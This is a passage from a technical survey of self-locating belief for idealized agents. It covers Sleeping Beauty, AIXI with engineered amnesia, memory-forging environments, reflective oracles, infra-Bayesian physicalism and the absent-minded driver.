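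Halpern defends the double-halfer's answers by distinguishing the probability of heads *given* that it is Monday from its probability once Beauty has *learned* that it is Monday. The two kinds of probability can differ. For example, someone may think that if a very clever friend were deceiving him, he would never find out. His probability of finding out, given that the friend is deceiving him, is then low, but once he learns of the deception, he is certain that he has found out. In Halpern's model, a Beauty who is told that it is Monday is in a state that occurs exactly once whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2. A Beauty who is told nothing can still have a probability of 2/3 for heads given that it is Monday.

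The coloured papers cause more trouble for this position. With her eyes shut, Beauty considers four equally likely combinations of coin and die, and the dividing rule gives heads 1/2. When she opens her eyes and sees red, she can rule out the combination of heads and a blue paper on Monday, so the rule now gives heads 1/3. Blue paper would have ruled out the other heads combination, again leaving 1/3. She therefore knows before she looks that either colour will lower her confidence in heads. Halpern proves that the dividing rule satisfies a version of the Reflection Principle for agents that forget nothing, but the proof doesn't cover Beauty here, because on a second awakening she has forgotten the first paper.

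A double-halfer can say that Beauty learns from the paper that an awakening with that colour occurs, which is more likely if there are two awakenings. If the friend rolled the die afresh each day, her credence in heads would be 2/5 instead of 1/3, as it was for the robots that each recorded one random bit. But almost any room contains some random detail that could serve as the paper does, so the double-halfer's 1/2 holds only for a Beauty who notices no such detail. On Elga's view, the only change that needs a special explanation is the move from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking. After that, Beauty can condition in the usual way, and her credence stays at 1/3 when she sees the paper.

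A different defence of 1/2 uses two kinds of probability. In *Credence and self-location*, Peter Lewis (2010) assigns 1/2 to "the coin landed heads" and 1/3 to "the coin landed heads and it is Monday". Beauty knows that she is awake, so for her these claims are true in the same cases. Lewis can give them different probabilities only by denying that an ordinary proposition is a special kind of centered one. A robot that kept both numbers would need another rule to decide which to act on.

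### Whether forgetting matters

The Sleeping Beauty dispute can arise without the drug. Titelbaum points out that the researchers could wake Beauty once and, after tails, wake a perfect copy of her in an identical room at the same time. She would then lack a description that picks out "I", rather than one that picks out "today". Halpern removes the forgetting differently, with an agent that can't feel time pass and is told that the experiment ends after one round on heads or two on tails. The agent forgets nothing but still has the same three points to choose from. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* likewise treats forgetting and location in time as separate issues that Sleeping Beauty combines.

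A machine therefore needs more than a perfect log to locate itself in time. If the log drops repeated entries to save space and the machine has no clock, one "door" entry could stand for one time step or ten. A counter that keeps running when the power fails would prevent this, because the machine's evidence would then fit only one moment in each run.

### Building amnesia into AIXI's environment

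AIXI predicts from its entire history, and its definition includes no way to forget. To put such an agent in Beauty's position, a designer has to build the forgetting into the environment. In one proposed construction, the environment starts a second AIXI with the same reward function, feeds it the altered history and lets it act in place of the first. At the end, the environment gives the first agent the second agent's total reward. This counts as changing the first agent's memory because two AIXIs with the same reward function differ only in their histories. Others see no need for a special construction, because the universal prior already includes a program that writes the history remaining after the erasure straight onto the agent's tape.

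People who have studied the case disagree about the probabilities this agent would assign, which they work out by counting the bits each hypothesis needs. One side counts one bit for the coin and, after tails, one more bit for the day. This gives heads a probability of 1/2 and each of the two tails awakenings 1/4, the same values Lewis gives.

The other side starts from an agent with a great deal of data, whose shortest hypotheses consist of physics and a bridge. The same bridge works for Monday whether the coin landed heads or tails, but Tuesday needs a different one because the program has to leave out the data that the drug erased. A rough guess on this side gave probability 0.49 each to Monday with heads and Monday with tails, and 0.02 to Tuesday, which corresponds to about 4.6 extra bits for Tuesday.

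Defenders of the first answer reply that the bridge could search the universe for anything that encodes the agent's memories and then read what comes next. On Tuesday the same memories exist in the same format, only slightly later, so the search would find them as easily as on Monday. But the bridge would still have to specify which of the two matches to use. If it uses the first match by default, Monday again takes a shorter description than Tuesday, and the numbers move back toward the second answer.

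A third possible bridge specifies a date, with dates of equal length in both worlds. It gives Elga's numbers, much as coordinates gave SIA's answer for the incubator.

| How the program finds the awakening | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number, with one bit for either tails awakening | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% |
| By following the agent, with 4.6 more bits for Tuesday | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |
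| By date, with equally long dates in both worlds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

The dispute is over whether the bridge follows a continuous stream of data or a pattern of memories through time. A bridge that follows the data stream needs extra bits to specify the erasure as an exception, while one that follows the memories can pick out their pattern wherever it occurs. The universal prior doesn't determine which bridge is shorter, and the agent can't learn this from repeated experiments if each one erases the evidence.

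The middle row comes close to the double-halfer's answers without breaking the rule of conditioning, but only because it gives Tuesday a probability close to zero. Halpern pointed out that if the two Mondays are equally likely, heads can have a probability of 1/2 only if Tuesday has a probability of zero, which he called quite unreasonable. An agent with the middle row's probabilities that wakes on Tuesday will be 98 percent sure that it is Monday.

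### When the environment can write the memory

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask what an agent could know if its environment could rewrite its memory at any time. In their model, each output of the environment becomes the agent's entire memory for the next step. This memory may be the true history with one more entry, or a forgery.

An agent that always acts by a fixed rule can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have done what its memory records. Suppose a robot's rule is to move up after seeing a door and to stay put otherwise. A log entry of "no door, moved up" must then be false. But a forger who knows the rule can avoid such inconsistencies. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the history grow for a number of steps, deletes the last half of those steps, changes the last remaining observation, and then continues. Every action in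 the log still fits the rule. The number of alterations can grow in proportion to elapsed time without the agent ever noticing.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, since the log would be too short. It doesn't help against a forger who writes a false history of the right length, and to do this the forger has to predict what the agent would have done in events that never happened. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that some agents are easier to predict than others:

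- An agent that seeks correct predictions eventually settles into behaviour that a program can compute. An environment could then swap a history full of 0s for one full of 1s, and back again, at every step without being caught.
- A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI stops exploring in some environments, and from then on a forger can deceive it in the same way.
- An agent that seeks knowledge keeps trying whatever would separate its remaining hypotheses. If a forger could predict its actions, some hypotheses would never face a test, which contradicts a proof that this agent learns its environment. The forger can therefore deceive it only finitely often, unless some simple transformation turns one consistent history into another.

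Encrypting the memory wouldn't protect the agent in general, because many environments give it no way to write to its own memory.

Resetting the memory also changes which policies are good. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that records the agent's second action and afterwards rewards only a different one. Until the agent gets a reward, the environment keeps resetting its memory to the same state. A deterministic agent therefore repeats its action every time and never gets the reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin gets the reward half the time.

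An agent that knows about the danger can't assume that its memory is a record of the past, and it doesn't know how many steps have gone by. Orseau and Ring propose that it treat its present memory $m$ as a single observation made at an unknown time. For environments that ignore the agent's actions, the probability of that observation is

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t = m} \gamma_t$$

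Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of the environment program $q$, and $U(q)_t$ is the memory that $q$ produces at time $t$. The weight of time $t$ is $\gamma_t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of these weights. An environment that produces $m$ at every step gives $m$ probability 1, while one that runs through all possible memories without repetition gives $m$ only the weight of the one time it appears.

The formula adds a term for every occurrence of $m$, so it works like Halpern's multiplying rule with a discount for later times. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is modeled by two equally weighted programs, one for heads and one for tails. If Tuesday counts half as much as Monday, heads gets 40 percent, tails on Monday 40 percent and tails on Tuesday 20 percent. With no discount, each gets a third. With a very steep discount, the probability of Tuesday approaches zero and that of heads approaches 1/2.

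When actions matter, the agent faces a regress. To work out what it probably did, it has to know how it would have chosen, and that choice depended on what it then believed about its past and future. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by giving every possible sequence of past actions equal weight, whether or not the agent would have chosen it.

The evidence doesn't justify the discount, which is there only because infinitely many times can't all have equal weight. Orseau and Ring suggest that the closest option to equal weights is to weight each time by the length of its shortest description, which favours round numbers. They suspect there may be no canonical way to assign a probability to a memory.

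## Finding the agent's own computation in a model of the world

Every method so far for weighing locations starts with a list of places where the agent might be. The prisoners in the dungeon know that each of the hundred cells holds one man, and the robot in the corridor knows which cells have robots in them. A model made of particles, or of bits on a tape, doesn't come with such a list, so the agent has to make one by finding the processes in the model that carry out its own reasoning.

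Soares framed the problem as what it means for a Turing machine to embed an algorithm. The obvious tests fail even for a simple algorithm, such as "reach left if the left sensor fires, and reach right if it doesn't". Searching the model for the program's text finds a printout in a drawer but misses a robot that runs the same program in another programming language. Searching for the right behaviour finds a broken toy whose arm always goes left, because a robot running the program does the same when its left sensor happens to fire every time. Searching for physical states that match the program's steps finds far too many matches, because a long enough table can pair the states of a rock with the steps of any program.

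Even a perfect test wouldn't help an agent whose hypotheses leave out every world that contains it. Soares's bounded inductor has this defect, because any world that runs it takes more steps than it allows each hypothesis. For example, if it runs each of the roughly 2,000 programs of up to 10 bits for 1,000 steps per turn, it needs about two million steps per turn. Raising the limit doesn't fix this, because the number of steps the inductor needs rises by the same factor.

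### Worlds that contain the agent's equals

A reflective oracle removes this gap between the agent and its hypotheses. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does machine $M$ output 1 with a probability above $p$?" It must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. The machines in these questions can toss coins and consult the same oracle.

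Machines can consult the oracle about themselves without contradiction because the oracle may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

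An agent can use such an oracle both to predict its environment and to choose its actions. The agent and each of its hypotheses are then machines with access to the oracle. A world that contains another agent of the same design is also such a machine, so the agent can consider it as a hypothesis. Suppose two of these agents play a game in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if the coins differ. The oracle can give answers that lead each agent to show heads half the time, whereas two perfect predictors with definite answers would contradict each other.

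Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI built on this device, partly because one reflective oracle is "limit-computable", which means that a program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle. So an algorithm can approximate the whole agent, and the approximation improves the longer it runs. Nobody has shown this for AIXI itself. But because the oracle-based agent has unlimited computing power, Wyeth and Hutter don't know how it would treat an opportunity to improve its own program.

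### Agents that predict their own actions

Joint AIXI, whose hypotheses have to predict its actions as well as its percepts, treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally probable hypotheses. Under the first, it goes left nine times in ten and a prize lies on the left. Under the second, it goes right nine times in ten and the prize lies on the right. Going left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90 percent, and going right does the same for the second. When planning, it therefore expects to find the prize with 90 percent probability whichever way it goes. Ordinary AIXI would put the chance at 50 percent, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions, so taking an action doesn't make either one more likely.

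Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI fails in a world that echoes each action, which shows that its predictions can be worse than AIXI's by more than any constant factor. They suspect that the reverse also holds in other cases but haven't proved it. They also describe a variant that reweights hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. In the example, going left would leave both hypotheses at 50 percent until the agent saw whether there was a prize. They prove that this variant gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it, so the variant can't fail in the same way in the echoing world.

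A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks one step ahead and picks the action that seems best, assuming it will then behave as it predicts. Its guarantees hold only if the policies it considers include an optimal one. Wyeth and Hutter report that their later paper with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor proves that reflective oracles supply a suitable set of policies. Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, so the agent learns nothing about other agents by learning about its own policy.

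Meulemans and colleagues drop that independence assumption. They show that if an agent gives simple universes more weight, its own policy always carries some information about the environment, because a universe takes fewer bits to describe if it uses the same program twice. Suppose the agent's program takes 30 bits to describe, a second agent with an unrelated program takes another 30, and an instruction to reuse the first program takes 5. A universe with a copy of the agent then has about 34 million times the weight of a universe with any one unrelated agent. There may be a billion such unrelated programs, so together they can have 32 times the weight of the copy. The agent would then give a probability of about 3 percent to the second agent being a copy, compared with one in a billion if the two programs were independent.

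Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to give their agents a "grain of truth", which means the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. The agents' predictions then converge to the right probabilities even if the agents are all learning and predicting one another at the same time.

None of these designs has to locate itself in a world, because each one predicts a stream of percepts and actions already marked as its own. Even the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do this, although their hypotheses describe universes that contain them. If a universe runs the same program in two places with different inputs, something has to determine which place supplies the agent's stream, and these designs have no separate procedure for working that out.

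### Looking for the agent's source code

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took a different approach in 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which a hypothesis describes the world without mentioning anyone's percepts. The agent knows its own source code and works out which inputs the world runs that code on. Those inputs are the data it should expect to receive if the hypothesis is true.

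Kosoy explained one motive to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera, turning every pixel black. A Cartesian agent describes the world through its pixels, so the hypothesis "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" is only slightly longer than the ordinary one. If the exception adds 10 bits, the agent gives this hypothesis about a thousandth of the ordinary one's weight, which is far too much for such a strange idea. Stating the same exception in the language of physics requires defining a camera, singling out this one and defining what it means for its pixels to be black. If that takes 200 bits, the agent can ignore the exception.

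The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too large for the agent to model completely. Instead of the single probability distribution of an ordinary Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which the even bits follow a rule and the odd bits follow some pattern that the agent has no hypothesis for. A Bayesian agent that assumes the odd bits are random may never learn the rule for the even bits, because its wrong predictions about the odd bits distort the weights of all its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that constrains only the even bits.

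Kosoy and Appel apply this to mathematics as well as physics. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one of them is right about all of the programs. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of "contributions" on pairs $(y, x)$ of a computational universe $y$ and a physical state $x$. A contribution is a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than one. If $L$ is a loss that the agent wants to keep low, its expected value is the highest that any member of the set gives:

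$$\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{y,x} \theta(y,x)\, L(y,x)$$

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a hypothesis of this kind into beliefs about which programs the world runs. It adds a third entry, $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that are physically indistinguishable from the true one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 7 and 9. If every member of $\alpha$ gives 63, the world runs the computation. Someone may have entered it into a calculator, for example, or laid out objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If the product differs between members, nothing in the physical world depends on it.

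The transform of $\Theta$, written $\text{Br}(\Theta)$, is the set of all contributions $\theta$ on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ that meet two conditions. First, $y$ must belong to $\alpha$ in every triple that gets any probability. Second, for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

$$\text{pr}\big(\chi\,(s \times \text{id})_*\,\theta\big) \in \Theta$$

To check the second condition, we first apply $(s \times \text{id})_*$, which replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. We then use $\chi$ to delete every triple in which $s(y)$ isn't in $\alpha$, and pr to drop $\alpha$ from the remaining triples. The result must be one of the contributions in the original hypothesis. Less formally, if the physical world doesn't depend on a program's output, it must be possible to change the output and keep the physical state without contradicting the hypothesis.

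A world with one program and one lamp illustrates the transform. The program outputs 0 or 1, but the agent doesn't know which and doesn't assign a probability to either. The lamp is dark or lit. The set $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$ if the world runs the program, and $\{0,1\}$ if it doesn't.

Suppose that, under the hypothesis, the lamp is lit if and only if the output is 1. Then a world where the output is 1 and the lamp is lit must run the program. If it didn't, $\alpha$ would be $\{0,1\}$, and changing the output to 0 would leave a triple that passes the deletion step. The hypothesis would then have to allow a lit lamp with an output of 0, which it doesn't. If $\alpha$ is $\{1\}$, changing the output to 0 takes it outside $\alpha$, so the deletion step removes the triple and no contradiction remains.

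Now suppose the lamp is lit half the time whatever the output is. Changing the output makes no difference to the lamp, so the world may not run the program at all.

In an intermediate case, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. Suppose the output is really 1. Let $a$ be the probability that the lamp is lit and the world doesn't run the program, and let $b$ be the probability that the lamp is dark and the world doesn't run it. If the output were changed to 0, the lamp would still be lit in the cases counted in $a$, so $a$ is at most 0.3. The lamp is dark with probability only 0.1, so $b$ is at most 0.1. Therefore $a + b$ is at most 0.4, and the world runs the program with probability at least 0.6. A world that ignores the program 40 percent of the time and otherwise sets the lamp by the program's output can produce the same probabilities.

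In general, if $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the probabilities of the physical states for the two outputs, the highest probability that the world doesn't run the program is their overlap:

$$\sum_x \min\big(\phi_0(x), \phi_1(x)\big)$$

This gives a possible answer to Soares's question. A world embeds a program to the extent that the world's physical state would be different if the program's output were different. The scratches on a rock would be the same whatever the program's output, so no table, however long, makes the rock run the program.

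### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

The lamp calculation works only because the agent had no probability for the output. Suppose instead that it gives an output of 1 a probability of 0.8, and that the lamp has nothing to do with the program. If the probabilities are to add up to one, the transform then requires the world to run the program for certain, although one would expect it to allow that the world doesn't. The hypothesis now contains only this one distribution and the contributions that lie below it, so changing every output to 0 must not give 0 a probability above 0.2. The cases in which the output was already 0 use up that 0.2, which leaves no room for cases in which the output was 1 and the world didn't run the program. Changing every output to 1 likewise rules out the cases in which the output was 0 and the world didn't run it.

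The same happens with any program, so for an ordinary Bayesian agent, more or less every world runs every program. An agent that wants to know whether the world depends on a program has to leave the program's output open, without even assigning it a probability. It must also leave its own future actions open in this way, or it can't ask what would happen if it acted differently.

For a related reason, the agent has to transform each physical hypothesis before averaging them. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another, and each hypothesis has a weight of one half. Both worlds run the program. But if the agent averages the hypotheses before applying the transform, the lamp is lit with probability one half whatever the program outputs, so the program seems to have no effect.

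The transform's results depend on what the agent knows about mathematics. If the agent's hypothesis rules out every product of 7 and 9 except 63, then $\alpha$ can contain only universes in which the product is 63, and every world counts as running the computation. Two agents who know different theorems might therefore disagree about which computations the same world runs. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this disagreement may be less fundamental than it looks, because once an agent has learned a theorem, its memory is a physical record of the theorem, so the world then depends on the theorem. They leave open whether this makes the facts about which programs are running objective.

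### How the agent finds itself

In the corridor, let $G$ be the robot's program. It takes the input "touch" or "no touch" and outputs "left" or "right", so there are four computational universes, one for each way of responding to the two inputs. World $w_1$ has one robot, and the box touches its sensor. Its movement depends only on the output for "touch", so $\alpha$ can contain the two universes that agree on that output. World $w_2$ has two robots, one of which touches the box. Their movements depend on both outputs, so $\alpha$ contains only one universe. The agent can tell from this that $w_1$ runs it on "touch" and that $w_2$ runs it on both inputs. It doesn't need a cell number or a rule that translates physical events into sensations, because the datum "touch" is the input on which the world runs the program.

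The agent chooses a complete policy instead of updating on its data. If the sensor doesn't fire, the agent's action matters only in worlds that run the agent on "no touch". It can therefore act as if it were in $w_2$, as the robot that updated its beliefs did. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a world that doesn't contain it.

When an input includes a memory of earlier events, the agent takes responsibility for its response only if the memory is real. Kosoy and Appel count a memory as real if the world also ran the program at each earlier point in it, with the actions it records. Without this condition, the agent would have to take responsibility for copies someone had created with false memories, and it couldn't learn anything from its own past. The theory also assumes that the agent's computer works properly.

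To test the theory, Kosoy and Appel translated ordinary Cartesian environments into it and proved that the translation doesn't change the loss the agent assigns to any policy. The result requires that nothing in the environment simulates the agent in situations that don't otherwise occur. If something does, the physicalist agent, unlike a Cartesian agent, counts the simulated history as one of its own.

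The agent's source code now contains the information that a bridge hypothesis would have contained, because it specifies what counts as an input and an output. The agent has to know that code in advance, so AIXI, which is uncomputable and has no code, has no physicalist version. A designer does, however, know the program they install more precisely than anyone knows the physics of the agent's surroundings. The theory also weakens simulators who write data at an address with a short description, because neither their false hypothesis nor the true one has to include an address. The simulators can still try other methods.

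### What the theory implies about copies

Two exact copies with the same data count as one, because the set $\alpha$ records whether the world runs the agent's program on an input, but not how often or where. If the robots in $w_2$ had identical inputs, the theory could not express the question of which one is the agent. The thick computer that an engineer slices in two causes no difficulty for the same reason, as the same computations run before and after the slicing.

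Copies with different data are separate histories, and the loss function determines how much each one matters. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel propose to take the history with the lowest loss:

$$L_{\text{phys}} = \min_{h}\; \max_{d \,\supseteq\, h} L(d)$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories that the world runs and $d$ over the complete lives that begin with $h$. Only the best-off copy counts. If the world stops running the agent before the end of its possible life, the formula fills in the rest with the worst continuation.

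Under this rule, if the lights in the incubator stay off, the man should bet as if heads and tails each had a probability of 1/2, because both worlds run his program on the same input. The result is more surprising if the lights go on and each man can then bet on the coin. The white-bearded man knows that it landed heads, so he wins his bet. The best-off man in the heads world therefore wins whatever the black-bearded man does, and the black-bearded man's choice matters only if the coin landed tails. He should bet on tails at any odds, as if he were certain of it.

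This doesn't mean that he believes in tails. The theory gives him no probability for "I am the man in the tails world" apart from the effect of his policy on the loss. A hypothesis influences his choice more if it makes the world more likely to run his program on his data. In this way the theory resembles Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, which updates on the existence of someone with the agent's memories. But a hypothesis has little influence if it has the world run the agent on nearly every possible input, because then nearly everything happens whatever the agent chooses. A world like Hutter's string of whole numbers, which contains all data somewhere, has little influence for this reason, not because the agent's address in it is long.

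### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a world runs a program but cannot show that it doesn't. For the lamp that is lit half the time whatever the program outputs, the transform allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the world runs the program. Kosoy and Appel defend this by pointing out that a closer look at the lamp might reveal small parts that do depend on the program. They wanted a more detailed description of the world to rule out possibilities without ever adding new ones.

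Combined with worst-case reasoning, this makes the agent respond to the absence of good things but not to the presence of bad ones. Suppose the program simulates a person in agony, and the agent's loss is 5 if the world runs it and 0 if not. The agent can't rule out that the world already runs it somewhere, so its expected loss is 5 for all three lamps, and it has no reason to prefer a world without the simulation. If the loss is instead 5 when the world *doesn't* run a program, the expected losses are 0 for the lamp that shows the output, 2 for the intermediate lamp and 5 for the unrelated one.

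Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. In symbols, the loss has to satisfy

$$L(y, \alpha') \le L(y, \alpha) \quad \text{whenever } \alpha' \subseteq \alpha$$

where the smaller set stands for a world that runs more computations. They prove that an agent with any other loss function behaves as if it had one that satisfies this inequality. For such an agent, the destruction of everything it cares about is the worst possible outcome, and adding another world that has no contact with this one can never make things worse. A selfish agent would always rank its death last and would never object to more copies of itself. Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

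Kosoy and Appel weren't sure what to make of this. They thought it most plausible that human beings aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that people who prefer death to some lives give some probability to surviving death. Finally, they suggested accepting the principle. An agent that followed it might do less harm than one would expect, because creating suffering uses resources that could go to something the agent values.

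*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* rejects that reassurance and traces the problem to worst-case reasoning in general. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. Many people think torturing a second exact copy of someone is less bad than torturing the first. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed will suppose the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this victim. If the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, and there are already a trillion, one more adds about half a millionth as much as the first did. The agent doesn't assume there are extra ice creams, because those would be good, so it chooses the torture. An ordinary Bayesian in a large universe might also believe in many copies, but would have no reason to expect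 more copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

A reply to the essay points out that the argument requires both worst-case reasoning and an agent with no information that limits what the unobserved parts of the world could be running. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes the agent has no such information because this gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description. Nobody knows yet whether learning requires those properties. The essay's example also depends on each additional copy counting for less. Someone who thinks every copy matters equally would still object to the torture, but would have to rebuild the theory, which counts exact copies as one.

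### A version without monotonicity

Ogren presents a different, "conservative" bridge transform, whose mathematics he credits to Kosoy. With it, an agent can conclude that the world doesn't run a particular program. It starts from the original transform, which he calls "liberal", and keeps only the contributions whose sets $\alpha$ are as large as possible. This amounts to assuming that the world runs no more than the hypothesis requires. A further step adds back whatever is needed to keep the agent from claiming to know the output of a program that the world doesn't run.

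For the three lamps, the two transforms give these results when running the program costs 5:

| When the lamp is lit | Original: probability that the program runs | Original: expected loss | Conservative: probability that the program runs | Conservative: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the output is 1 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 90% of the time for 1, 30% for 0 | 60% to 100% | 5 | 60% | 3 |
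| Half the time for either output | 0% to 100% | 5 | 0% | 0 |

An agent with the conservative transform would pay to replace the lamp that shows the output with either of the others, as one would hope if the program simulates a person in agony. A selfish agent can also take account of copies other than the best-off one. In the incubator with the lights on, this turns the disagreement about probability between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions into one about what to care about. An agent that averages the losses of the men in each world would bet on tails as if its probability were 2/3, as under the self-sampling assumption. An agent that adds up the losses would bet as if it were 1/2, as under the self-indication assumption.

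Keeping only the largest sets loses the property that Kosoy and Appel wanted to protect. They considered this change in 2021 but rejected it as an easy way out that would probably damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren gives a small counterexample. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state, and a program's output is 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes with certainty that the world doesn't run the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes with certainty that the world does run it. Under the original transform, the agent would have left both possibilities open before learning the output, so the new information wouldn't have contradicted its earlier beliefs.

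Whether this matters in practice depends on how such agents learn, which the theory barely covers so far. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the framework to quantum physics but describes it as still somewhat tentative. Ogren regards the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. In particular, the framework lacks a regret bound, a proven limit on how much worse an agent does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy and Appel had hoped that dropping bridge rules would improve such bounds, because learning can become much slower as hypotheses get longer. For instance, an agent that has to guess an $n$-bit password may need about $2^n$ attempts. Solomonoff induction has a proven bound on its prediction errors, though it has no separate belief about where the agent is. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines where the agent's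 program runs, but there is no proof of how much experience an agent would need to use that definition well.

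## Choosing actions without knowing which copy one is

An agent that can't tell which of several places it is in still has to act, and it may face the same choice in each. The problem arises even without copies or amnesia drugs. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man planning his drive home. Taking the first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), taking the second gets him home (worth 4), and passing both leaves him at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

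### The absent-minded driver

If the driver has to choose one action for every exit, he should keep going and sleep at the motel, because exiting whenever he can would take him to the disastrous area. He can do better by randomizing. If he continues past each exit with probability $p$, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

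The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to an exit. On many such trips, he would reach the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so he is 60 percent confident that this is the first. He considers continuing with some new probability $p$ from now on. If $\alpha$ is his confidence that he is at the first exit, he expects

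$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p)$$

which is highest at $p = (7\alpha - 3)/(6\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, he should continue with probability 1/3, which he now values at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to his plan. His preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. But if he switches to 1/3 at every exit, including the first, he follows a plan that is worth only 1. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

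Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry deny that there is a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), they argue that the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him, so he should take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he leaves the highway now, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he expects 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, gets the same result by treating the driver as two agents, one for each exit, who don't know which of them will act first. This game has a second solution, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. A single driver can't achieve that because he can't assign himself one of the two roles.

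Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that it is also odd for the driver to treat his choice as a single event that gives him no information about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They add a case in which he does control what he does at the later exit. At each exit, he runs a program that computes the rational probability of continuing. He can then replace it with one that continues with a different fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program computes 2/3. If the driver assumes that he kept the program at any earlier exit, he gains by switching to 1/3. But if he is the sort of driver who switches, he would have done so at the first exit and never had the option again. Having the option now would show that he is at the first exit, where 2/3 is best.

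The driver's beliefs can also follow Halpern's dividing rule, which here splits the probability of each possible trip among its exits. Under this rule, reaching an exit doesn't change the probabilities of the three outcomes, so the plan is still worth 4/3. Each rule for beliefs leads back to the best plan if the driver combines it with the right view of what his choice affects:

| Rule for his beliefs | What he takes his choice to settle | Stable probability of continuing | Worth in the bar |
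|---|---|---|---|
| Count every exit he reaches | this exit only | 67% | 1.33 |
| Count every exit he reaches | this exit and any later one | 44% | 1.19 |
| Divide each trip among its exits | this exit only | 74% | 1.32 |
| Divide each trip among its exits | every exit | 67% | 1.33 |

In the first and third rows, the driver uses causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. In the last row, he uses evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how well he should expect things to go given that he takes it. His choice at this exit is strong evidence of his choice at the other, though it doesn't cause it.

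### Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have tried to settle what Sleeping Beauty should believe by looking for bets that exploit her. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock (2004) proposed one against halfers, who give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that gains her 15 on tails and loses her 15 on heads. At every awakening, he sells her a bet that gains her 10 on heads and loses her 10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, so she wins 15 and loses 20. She loses 5 overall either way. A halfer thinks each bet is fair when it is offered, so a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept it.

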